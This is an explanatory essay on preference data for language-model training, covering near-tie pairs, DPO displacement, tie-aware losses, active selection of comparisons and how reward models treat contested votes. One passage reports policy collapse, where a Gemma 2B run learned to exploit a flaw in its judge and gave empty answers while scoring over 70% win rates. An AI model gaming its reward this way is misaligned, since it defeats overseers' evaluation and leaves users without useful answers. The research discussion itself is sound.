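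Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred answer, also kept the refusal rate from falling but raised it less. Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so a developer might get much of the benefit by dropping pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply.

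*ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in models that process images, where the preferred answer's implicit reward rose briefly under DPO and then declined. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on a single pair works as intended, and suggests that displacement comes from spillover between similar answers in a larger dataset. Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiments show that displacement can occur without a larger dataset. The results are compatible if the first update raises the preferred answer's probability and later updates lower it.

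### Similar answers and equally good answers

Two answers can be equally good without being similar. Two essays may deserve the same mark and not share a sentence, while two solutions to a sum may differ only in the last digit, which makes one of them wrong. The two solutions are a clear-cut pair, but displacement is a greater risk for them than for the essays. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to answers that are similar by a model's own measures, and a rating gap doesn't capture that similarity.

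*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found that the two responses in UltraFeedback pairs with small rating gaps tended to be slightly less similar to each other than those in other pairs, as measured by a separate embedding model. The paper attributes this to the embedding model, but its other tests also suggest that displacement isn't the main problem in chat training. Dropping the tenth of UltraFeedback with the highest CHES scores lowered Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 9.4% to 8.1%, and dropping half lowered it to 6.2%. Training with each of three losses designed to prevent displacement gave scores below 5%.

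Random labels are a simpler explanation. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares training on 5,000 pairs at each of three rating gaps, and argues that a judge's occasional mistake is less likely to reverse the ranking when the gap is wide. Scores on the last step of Multi-IF, an instruction-following test, were 61.3 for gaps of at least 3, 59.8 for gaps of 2 and 59.4 for gaps of 1.

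The harm also depends on the model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* used DPO on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings. Llama 3 8B's raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both answers in each pair were good, and to 7.6% when both were poor. Mistral 7B's rose slightly in both cases, from 1.2% to about 2%.

### Imitating one answer from each near-tie

The same paper's method, MixDPO, uses near-ties without comparing their answers. Because DPO had worked less well as the rating gap shrank, MixDPO applies it only to pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, from widest to narrowest. It then switches to SFT on the preferred answers from the other 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset, and ignores their rejected answers.

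| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.2 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.6 |

MixDPO did better than DPO on most of these measures, but on Arena-Hard it lowered Llama's score by nearly four points. The paper compares MixDPO, with a tuned learning rate, mostly to models released by other researchers, which may exaggerate the gains.

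The comparisons in the near-ties probably didn't contribute much, because in the SFT stage the label only decides which of two almost equally good answers the model imitates. Training the model to imitate the rejected answers instead would test this directly, and it should work about as well if the pairs really are near-ties.

The paper's ablations also support this. Adding the SFT stage after training on the easy pairs clearly raised the length-adjusted score but not the raw win rate. The paper suggests that SFT counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers. Training on a few thousand answers of ordinary length could do that without any comparisons. The gain in the raw win rate must have come mainly from the earlier stage, which sorted the pairs and kept near-ties out of DPO.

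More imitation gave worse results. SFT on all of UltraFeedback's preferred answers, with no DPO, left both models with win rates below 3%. Raising the threshold so that half of the pairs went to SFT cut Llama's length-adjusted score from 14.4% to 3.8%. The score also fell, to 8.7%, when the closest tenth of pairs was swapped with the next closest, so that the closest pairs went to DPO. This could mean that the closest pairs are especially good to imitate or especially bad for DPO.

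### Dropping near-ties or giving them less weight

Most developers choose a simpler solution. Meta's annotators for Llama 3 graded each preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained both its reward model and its policy only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". It also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss, partly to stop preferred answers from losing probability. It left formatting tokens out of the loss because the loss pushes the probability of tokens that appear in both answers up and down at once.

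A year earlier, Meta had kept the near-ties. *Llama 2* (2023) gives its reward-model loss as

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m ),

where m depends on the annotator's stated strength of preference. In the larger of two versions that Meta tested, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better or unsure". If the reward model already scores the winner one point higher, the weight of the push is 0.27 without the margin term and 0.88 with m at 3. Near-ties, with m at 0, count as much as they would in the ordinary loss.

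The larger margin had a small effect on accuracy, raising it from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs where one answer was significantly better and lowering it from 54.5% to 54.3% where one was negligibly better. It also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, which can cause problems in reinforcement learning.

A developer can instead multiply each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so that near-ties count less. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses such a loss and cites earlier tests in which this approach beat both the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and the margin term. But *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several losses and found that the ordinary one gave the best balance across chat, safety and reasoning.

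### Letting a tie be a tie

Another option is to record ties and train on them as ties. In Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate between two models was 11.4%, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* The Bradley-Terry model doesn't include ties as a possible outcome. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that making judges pick a winner distorts the preference strengths a reward model learns.

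Rao and Kupper extended Bradley-Terry in 1967 by assuming that a judge can't notice a difference smaller than some threshold α. If d is the margin between two answers, the better one wins with probability σ(d − α), the worse one wins with probability σ(−d − α), and the rest are ties:

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

With α at 1.1, equally good answers tie half the time, and answers three points apart tie 11% of the time.

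*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts this formula into DPO. A tie label then pushes the implicit gap towards zero. If the gap is already zero, a tie label has no effect, whereas a forced label would push the gap in one direction or the other with weight 0.5.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on translation by sampling 32 translations of each sentence from a model and scoring them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear-cut pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training made translations worse. With the tie-aware loss, a model trained on both kinds of pairs translated about as well as one trained with DPO on clear-cut pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the reference model.

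For the model trained only on clear-cut pairs, the gaps on new tied pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13, so the model strongly preferred one of two equally good translations in most cases. The tie-aware loss reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same fault in reward models for video and reports that a tie-aware loss brings the margins of tied pairs close to zero.

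Chen also presented results on school mathematics when the paper on ties appeared at a conference in 2025. If all eight of a model's sampled solutions to a problem were correct, two of them chosen at random formed a tied pair. Including these pairs in training gave better results than ordinary DPO, because the model kept more of its correct answers.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to find ties without asking judges. Their method compares each pair's implicit gap with a running average during training. It relies on the label when the gap is well above average, leans towards reversing the label when the gap is well below average, and leans towards treating the pair as a tie when the gap is near average. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the resulting models won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

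However, this kind of tie reflects the policy's uncertainty, which may differ from the judges'. The method could also reverse a correct label when the policy is confidently wrong, as could happen with the green-bean pair, which has an implicit gap of −2.

### What filtering removes

Discarding near-ties removes the evidence that some answers are equally good, which is why the translation model learned to rank some of them above others. It can also remove small differences that matter. *DCRM* (2025) found that preferred answers differ from rejected ones, in features such as helpfulness and truthfulness, in much the same way that a model's answers change after training. A difference that rarely appears in the training pairs is therefore unlikely to appear in the model's answers.

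Two short biographies of a chemist might be identical except that one gives the wrong year of birth. A judge who rates overall quality may give both an 8, and a filter that removes near-ties would then discard the pair. But the pair is unusually useful for teaching accuracy, because the answers have the same length, tone and layout. Pairs with a wide rating gap usually differ in several ways, so a model can learn to rank them from differences other than accuracy.

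Such a pair is also a likely source of displacement under DPO, because its two texts are nearly identical. Adding an SFT term reduces that risk. Training a separate reward model on the pair avoids displacement at that stage, because a reward model outputs scores, not probabilities that could shift to other answers.

There is some evidence that filtering reduces truthfulness. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, ordinary DPO raised Mistral 7B's TruthfulQA score from 42.9 to 53.1. Selective DPO, which drops the hardest half of the pairs, reached only 46.0, while MixDPO reached 52.1. With Llama 3 8B, however, Selective DPO scored 53.9 and ordinary DPO 53.5, so filtering did worse than ordinary DPO in only one of the two models.

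Filtering also becomes more expensive as models improve. While Meta was developing Llama 2, the share of pairs that annotators marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply because both answers were increasingly good. A developer who discards those pairs pays for more and more labels without training on them.

Near-ties are worth keeping only if their labels reflect a real difference. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on about 55% of pairs in which they rated one response negligibly better, little more than chance. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often gave near-ties in UltraFeedback identical scores, and that its ratings agreed with human judgments only 59–68% of the time. An annotator who looks up the chemist's year of birth can label the biographies correctly every time, but one who doesn't will choose at random, and the pair will then teach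 the model no more than the two names for a grey cat.

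## Does choosing comparisons by uncertainty beat choosing at random?

A developer who discards near-ties after labelling has already paid for the labels. Active learning is meant to avoid this waste by choosing which pairs to label, usually the ones the model is least sure about. Whether this works depends on what the developer is training. Selecting by uncertainty has often improved reward models, though only slightly in the largest test. In the same test, DPO worked less well with uncertainty selection than with random selection, and much better with rules that selected pairs with wide gaps in quality.

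### Uncertainty that labels can remove

A reward model may give a pair 50/50 odds because it has seen too little relevant data, or because the judges themselves are split. More labels can reduce the first kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic, but not the second, which they call aleatoric.

A single model's odds don't show which kind is present, so developers often train an ensemble, meaning several copies of the reward model with different random starting points. The copies tend to agree on pairs that resemble their training data and to differ on pairs that don't. Suppose four copies estimate the chance that the first answer in each pair wins:

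| Pair | Estimates from the four copies (invented) | Average | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of 80: "12" or "roughly 20" | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 99% | 0 bits |
| Grey cat: "Ash" or "Smoky" | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Green beans: pressure canner or boiling | 5%, 5%, 95%, 95% | 50% | 0.71 bits |

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use expected information gain to choose comparisons for simulated control tasks. With an ensemble, it is

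gain = H( average of p ) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here p is one copy's estimate, and H measures its uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain winner to 1 for even odds. For the cat names, both terms are 1, so the ensemble would learn nothing from a label. For the green beans, the average estimate is just as uncertain, but each copy's own uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, so a label would help show which copies are right.

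Ensemble disagreement is a simpler and more common rule. Each copy predicts a winner, and the rule selects the pair that splits the copies most evenly. This can select near-ties that provide little information. If two copies give an answer a 49% chance of winning and two give it 51%, their predictions are evenly split, but the expected information gain is only 0.0003 bits.

An ensemble eventually can't distinguish contested pairs from near-ties. Once its copies have learned from enough votes on what to tell the dying father, they all predict an even split, and the expected gain from another vote drops to zero.

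### What each rule picks

| Rule | How it chooses | What it tends to pick |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest predicted margin | The model's odds are closest to 50/50 | Near-ties, contested pairs and pairs the model hasn't learned yet |
| Ensemble disagreement | The copies split most evenly over the winner | Unfamiliar pairs and some near-ties |
| Expected information gain | The copies are confident but contradict each other | Unfamiliar pairs that probably have a clear winner |
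| D-optimal batch | The whole batch has the largest determinant of Fisher information | Varied pairs, often with moderate margins |
| Double Thompson sampling | Each answer has the highest score in a random draw | Two strong answers |
| Largest plausible gap | One answer could plausibly beat the other by the most | A strong answer and a weak one |

The last two rules need a range of plausible scores for each answer, which an ensemble can provide. Suppose a prompt has five answers. Two strong ones have ranges of 4.4 to 4.8 and 4.2 to 4.6, two with uncertain scores have ranges of 1.0 to 4.0 and 1.0 to 3.8, and a bad one has a range of 0.2 to 0.8.

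Double Thompson sampling draws a random score from each answer's range and takes the answer with the highest draw, then repeats this until it gets a different answer. In this example it always pairs the two strong answers, which makes sense because the rule was designed to find the best answer. A reversed version takes the highest-scoring answer from one draw and the lowest-scoring from another, so it pairs a strong answer with the bad one.

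The largest-plausible-gap rule is deterministic. It pairs the first strong answer with the bad one because their scores could differ by as much as 4.8 − 0.2 = 4.6. A rule based only on uncertainty would pair the two unpredictable answers, because the chance that the first beats the second could be anywhere from 6% to 95%.

### Selecting pairs for a reward model

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on HH-RLHF, using three language models with two to eight billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. Each rule then selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from a random 20,000 of these. An existing reward model supplied the labels, and a small network learned to predict them from numerical summaries of the text. They tested the network by having it rank 500 answers to each of 2,000 new prompts.

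Two D-optimal rules gave the best rankings and varied least between runs. One scored each new batch by itself, and the other also counted the information from earlier batches. In a two-dimensional illustration, the D-optimal rule compared many points with a few shared ones, so their scores can be compared with each other. The smallest-margin rule mostly compared points with similar rewards, and a widest-margin rule kept comparing extreme points with many others.

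Most rules worked better when they could also pair answers to different prompts, and the smallest-margin rule improved the most. This is probably because evenly matched answers to the same prompt are often alike, while evenly matched answers to different prompts can still differ in many ways. One reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiments included no contested pairs.

D-optimal selection has a weakness when the goal is to rank pairs correctly, because it can spend labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead choose the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, which they define as

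remaining uncertainty = uncertainty in the margin − size of the estimated margin.

| Pair (invented) | Estimated margin | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 ± 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 ± 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 ± 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rule that picks the widest range would select pair A, even though its winner is settled. One that picks the smallest margin would select pair C, where little is left to learn. Zhao and Jun's rule selects pair B.

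Zhao and Jun prove that choosing comparisons by uncertainty can save many labels. In their example, each of d pairs depends on a different parameter, and the true margin is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small margin ε. Finding the winner of a pair with margin m takes roughly 1/m² labels. A rule that spreads its labels evenly gives every pair as many as the hardest one needs, for a total of about d/ε². Zhao and Jun's rule stops labeling each pair once its winner is clear, so it needs only about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε at 0.1, that is about 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

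The saving depends on the developer wanting to know the winner of every pair. If "Ash" beats "Smoky" by a margin of 0.01, establishing that takes about 10,000 labels by the same formula, which no developer would want to pay for. The proof also assumes there are no exact ties, which no number of labels could settle.

Zhao and Jun trained simple reward models on HH-RLHF in batches of 50 labels and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly, while smallest-margin selection started slowly and later caught up. Their rule also picked better answers from sets of eight, as scored by two outside reward models, though its advantage over D-optimal selection was smaller and some confidence intervals included zero.

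Smallest-margin selection did worst in a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs all depended on overall quality and the same one other feature. The rule kept selecting these pairs, which provided too little information about the remaining features to decide many of the easy pairs.

### Nine rules and thirty models

The largest test covered both reward models and DPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 30 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 answers. A large Qwen model rated answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average won. After every 64 prompts, an ensemble learned from the labels and updated its range of plausible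 scores for each answer.

Four of the nine rules did not use the ensemble. Random selection took any two answers. The original UltraFeedback method rated four random answers and paired the best with one of the other three. MaxMin rated all 30 and paired the best with the worst. DeltaQwen used no ratings and always labelled the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. It is based on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is.

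The other five rules used the ensemble. InfoMax picked the pair with the most uncertain outcome, so it most directly tests choosing by uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) and the related MaxMinLCB looked for strong answers. DeltaUCB, which picked the pair with the largest plausible gap, and double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) were the paper's own proposals.

Melikidze and colleagues then used each rule's pairs to train the same eight-billion-parameter SFT model, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The gains below are in percentage points over that starting model. The DPO column shows the average gain across GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, a test of instruction following, and the reward-model column shows the gain on RewardBench 2.

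| Rule | Winners' average rating | Losers' average rating | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback method | 4.7 | 3.8 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | 4.9 | 4.6 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 4.7 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| MaxMin | 4.9 | 1.6 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 | 2.9 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
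| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

InfoMax trained a reward model that scored 1.9 points higher than the one trained with random selection, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. Its DPO gain was only about a third as large as random selection's, and that 3-point shortfall is well above their 0.8-point threshold for DPO.

The quality gap between winners and losers explains the DPO results better than the quality of the winners does. DTS picked excellent winners, but its losers were nearly as good, and the model improved by only 2.3 points. InfoMax mostly chose answers from small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict, and its average gap was only 0.5. The four rules with gaps of at least 1.6 all improved the model by more than 11 points.

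More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, where DRTS gained 26 points and random selection gained 8. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS still gained an average of 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random selection, so the benefit wasn't limited to a chat style that the judge liked.

This doesn't mean that estimating uncertainty improved DPO, since MaxMin and DeltaQwen did about as well without it. The ensemble made it possible to find wide gaps with fewer ratings. DRTS and DeltaUCB need ratings for only two answers per prompt, whereas MaxMin needs them for all 30. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs did better than models trained on 60,000 random ones. It is unclear how much of this came from active learning, because the ensemble was built on a strong existing reward model and none of the nine rules simply paired the answers that this model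 scored highest and lowest.

The advantage is less secure for reward models than for DPO. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward-model gain was 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the gain from random pairs in a single run. The DPO gains held up better, averaging 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

DeltaQwen produced the best DPO result and by far the worst reward model. Its pairs always come from the same two models, so a reward model can learn to tell them apart without learning much about quality in general. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to this lack of variety. DeltaQwen also did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules.

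### An "uncertainty" method that picks confident pairs

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues proposed an early active-learning method for DPO. It selects the pairs on which the model is most certain, though later papers often call it uncertainty-based. In each round, the model writes two answers to each of several thousand prompts, and the method picks the 128 pairs whose answers differ most in implicit reward. GPT-4 labels these pairs, and DPO then trains the original model again on all the labels collected so far.

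Shen and colleagues credit Muldrew and colleagues with both the widest-margin rule and its opposite, the smallest-margin rule, which they call entropy sampling. The word "entropy" probably caused the confusion. Muldrew and colleagues do use entropy in an optional first step, but to measure how unsure the model is about what to write, not about which answer is better. A request for a cat's name has high entropy because many names would do, whereas a request for 15% of 80 has low entropy.

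The method was meant to find pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly, since these get the most weight in DPO's updates. But it selects pairs before their labels are known, so it also picks ones that the model ranks confidently and correctly, which get almost no weight. Suppose the selected pairs have a gap of 3 and the model is wrong about 30% of them. Their average weight is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, less than the 0.5 for a pair with no gap. By this argument, wide gaps are better only if the model's confident rankings are wrong more than half the time. A more plausible reason for the method's success is that answers with a wide gap tend to differ more, so their labels are less random.

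Muldrew and colleagues tested the method on two models with about 800 million parameters each and averaged the results over nine runs. One model completed film reviews in a positive tone. With 256 labels, it beat its starting version 82% of the time, compared with 76% for random selection. With 768 labels, the gap was smaller, at 90% compared with 88%. The other model summarised Reddit posts. With 512 labels, it beat human-written summaries 60% of the time, compared with 56% for random selection.

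Choosing by uncertainty had no clear advantage over choosing at random in the first batch of 128 in either task. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit gap is zero and the method has no basis for choosing.

### Random selection with newer models

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested the two-step version of this method on four newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. This version keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the widest implicit gaps, so the results are little evidence about choosing near-ties. The models trained on fresh pairs of their own answers to prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one from Skywork, a safety-focused one (Beaver), and three versions of GPT-5.

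Active selection did not reliably raise the win rate over the SFT model. Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. When Qwen2.5 7B trained on UltraFeedback prompts with the GPT-5 judges, its win rate was 53% to 58% with random selection and 49% to 52% with active selection. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

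Choosing comparisons by uncertainty helped mainly by sometimes preventing a collapse, in which the policy learns to exploit a flaw in the judge and stops giving useful answers. In one Gemma 2B run with Beaver as the judge, all 16 sampled answers were empty after 500 training steps, even though the win rate was above 70%. To detect collapses, Oh and colleagues tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

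| Task and judge | Model | Change in accuracy, random selection | Change in accuracy, active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | −9.6 points | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma 2B | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Each figure averages three runs, so a single collapsed run can account for a drop of nine or ten points. Active selection protected Gemma on the harmlessness task but not on UltraFeedback, and with Llama it did worse than random selection. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six with random selection and in three with active selection. This suggests that active selection makes training somewhat more stable, but there are too few runs to be sure.

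### What the gains depend on

Selection can help only if some of the available pairs are much more useful than others. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to answers from the 15 largest models, the DPO results became much worse. Answers from the five largest and five smallest models worked nearly as well as answers from all 30. Oh and colleagues' models chose only among their own answers, which probably differed less in quality. They also estimated the gap themselves, whereas the ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* learned from an outside judge's labels. Variety can also hurt selection, as when Karamcheti and colleagues' selection rules kept choosing unanswerable questions about pictures.

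Results also depend on what active selection is compared with. Muldrew and colleagues compared their method mainly with random selection, using small models that still had much to learn. Oh and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned so much in pretraining that random pairs are enough to steer them. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DRTS easily beat random selection, but its DPO gain was only 1.6 points above MaxMin's and 1 point below DeltaQwen's. A developer who can already produce pairs with a wide quality gap may gain little from adding uncertainty estimates.

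A reward model has to rank many kinds of answers, so it benefits from varied comparisons, which random selection provides without extra work. A policy trained with DPO benefits more from a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one. But this depends on the training method, since random pairs worked remarkably well with IPO and SimPO when the dataset was large.

Uncertainty is less useful for choosing comparisons in large batches. If an ensemble is unsure about home canning, the 128 most uncertain pairs might all be about canning, even though a few labels would settle most of them. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found that simple estimates of removable uncertainty lead to such redundant choices, and that favouring varied prompts as well reduced the number of labels needed by 33% to 68%. *ActiveUltraFeedback* limits the problem by taking one pair from each prompt.

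D-optimal rules avoid some of this redundancy because they score a batch as a whole. Shen and colleagues still got better results from them with smaller batches, which let the reward model learn from each set of labels before the next batch is chosen. But smaller batches require more rounds of scoring and retraining. If a cheap LLM judge supplies the labels, the extra computing may cost more than the labels it saves. If food-safety experts supply them, a few minutes of computing costs little compared with having the experts label more pairs.

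## What do reward models learn from contested comparisons?

Most of the selection experiments took their labels from one reward model or one LLM judge, so they contained few or no contested pairs. When several people label the same pair, they often choose differently, but the reward model still gives each answer a single score. If it learned the votes perfectly, its scores would mostly reflect how often each answer wins, not how strongly people feel about the choice. In practice, the gap between its two scores tends to be almost as large for a contested pair as for a clear-cut one.

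### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets that keep each annotator's judgment. (A different group measured the influence of training pairs.) In MultiPref, four annotators compare each pair of answers and either declare a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5. A one-point difference between two answers counts as a slight preference, and a larger difference counts as a significant one.

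A pair "diverges" if annotators prefer different answers and at least one of them has a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. This definition is broader than that of a contested comparison, because one annotator may have a significant preference and another only a slight one. Pairs with a significant preference on each side make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

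The researchers read samples of diverging pairs to find out why people disagreed, and sorted the causes into ten categories. Disagreement over a pair can have more than one cause.

| Cause | What the annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How long the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
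| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Whether an answer is wrong, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Whether the model should hold back because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
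| Two refusals | How to turn the request down | 20% | 0% |

So a contested pair is usually not a moral dispute. In a typical MultiPref example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer takes 356 words while the other takes 53. Annotators can feel strongly about length without differing in their values, which bears on whether such pairs change the values a model expresses. The question of what to tell the dying father is an exception, and how common such exceptions are depends on the prompts. Safety and refusals come up much more often in MultiPref, probably because it includes some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

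The researchers judged the causes of disagreement by reading each pair, and their agreement with each other was moderate (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also sorted only the pairs on which annotators disagreed. Answers often differ in length when annotators agree, too, so a difference in length may not have caused the disagreement.

### Firm winners on divided pairs

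Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B. Some learned from each pair's majority label, and others from every annotator's label. The table shows the results for one that learned to predict annotators' combined HelpSteer2 ratings. The gap is the absolute difference between its scores for the two answers.

| How annotators judged the pair | Average gap in predicted rating |
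|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Most saw a tie | 0.86 |
| Preferences diverged | 1.22 |
| Preferences diverged, with a significant preference on each side | 1.34 |

Random errors alone would keep this kind of gap above zero, so the 0.86 gap for ties is a better baseline than zero. Against that baseline, the model scores the most contested pairs more like clear-cut pairs than like ties. Some of its confidence may be justified, because a pair also counts as diverging when three annotators outvote one, and the majority's choice is then a reasonable prediction.

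Training on every annotator's label made the models less confident on all types of pairs, not just divided ones. On MultiPref, the average probability the Bradley-Terry model gave the response it preferred fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with an agreed winner, and from 66% to 58% on ties. A narrow gap between the two responses' scores still didn't identify divided pairs. With all labels, a randomly chosen divided pair had a narrower gap than a randomly chosen undivided one only 44% of the time on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

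A likely reason is that the model is trained on only a few votes per pair and generalizes from similar pairs. If annotators prefer long answers slightly more often than short ones, the model can learn to score longer answers higher, even on pairs where annotators split. A perfect fit would only partly help, because Bradley-Terry gives two answers equal scores when annotators are evenly divided, just as it does when they have no preference.

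LLM judges have the same fault. Zhang and colleagues tested one on MultiPref, and it named a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of pairs with an agreed winner, but in only 43% of agreed ties.

### How pooled votes become a ranking

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model that learned the pooled votes perfectly would rank answers by their Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the other candidate answers. The result covers votes that depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the judge is or which instructions the judge received.

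Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the reward-model loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero. For an answer y compared with randomly drawn candidates z, this means

average of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average of P(y ≻ z) = Borda count of y.

The left side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited votes and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer.

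Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 60% of users are well off, and each user votes for the answer that benefits them more. The benefits here are invented.

| Answer | Benefit if well off (60%) | Benefit if low-income (40%) | Average benefit | Borda count | Learned score |
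|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Interview tips | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.40 | −0.27 |

The Pell Grant answer does the most good by far, and 40% of users strongly prefer it, but it loses both of its comparisons 60 to 40, so the reward model ranks it last. The scores look close, but the next stage of training magnifies the differences. If the policy starts equally likely to give each answer and β is 0.1, the policy that scores best on reward and penalty combined gives essay tips 93% of the time and mentions the Pell Grant 0.4% of the time.

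No other way of fitting the scores could fix this. If the Pell Grant answer were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average benefit would be 0.8 and it should rank last, but every vote would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the order of average benefits from such votes alone.

Developers who take a majority vote before training lose even more information. In this example, every label would then favour essay tips over interview tips and interview tips over the Pell Grant, so a 60–40 split would look unanimous and the gaps between scores could keep growing. Halpern and colleagues explain that taking a majority vote first replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities an answer wins.

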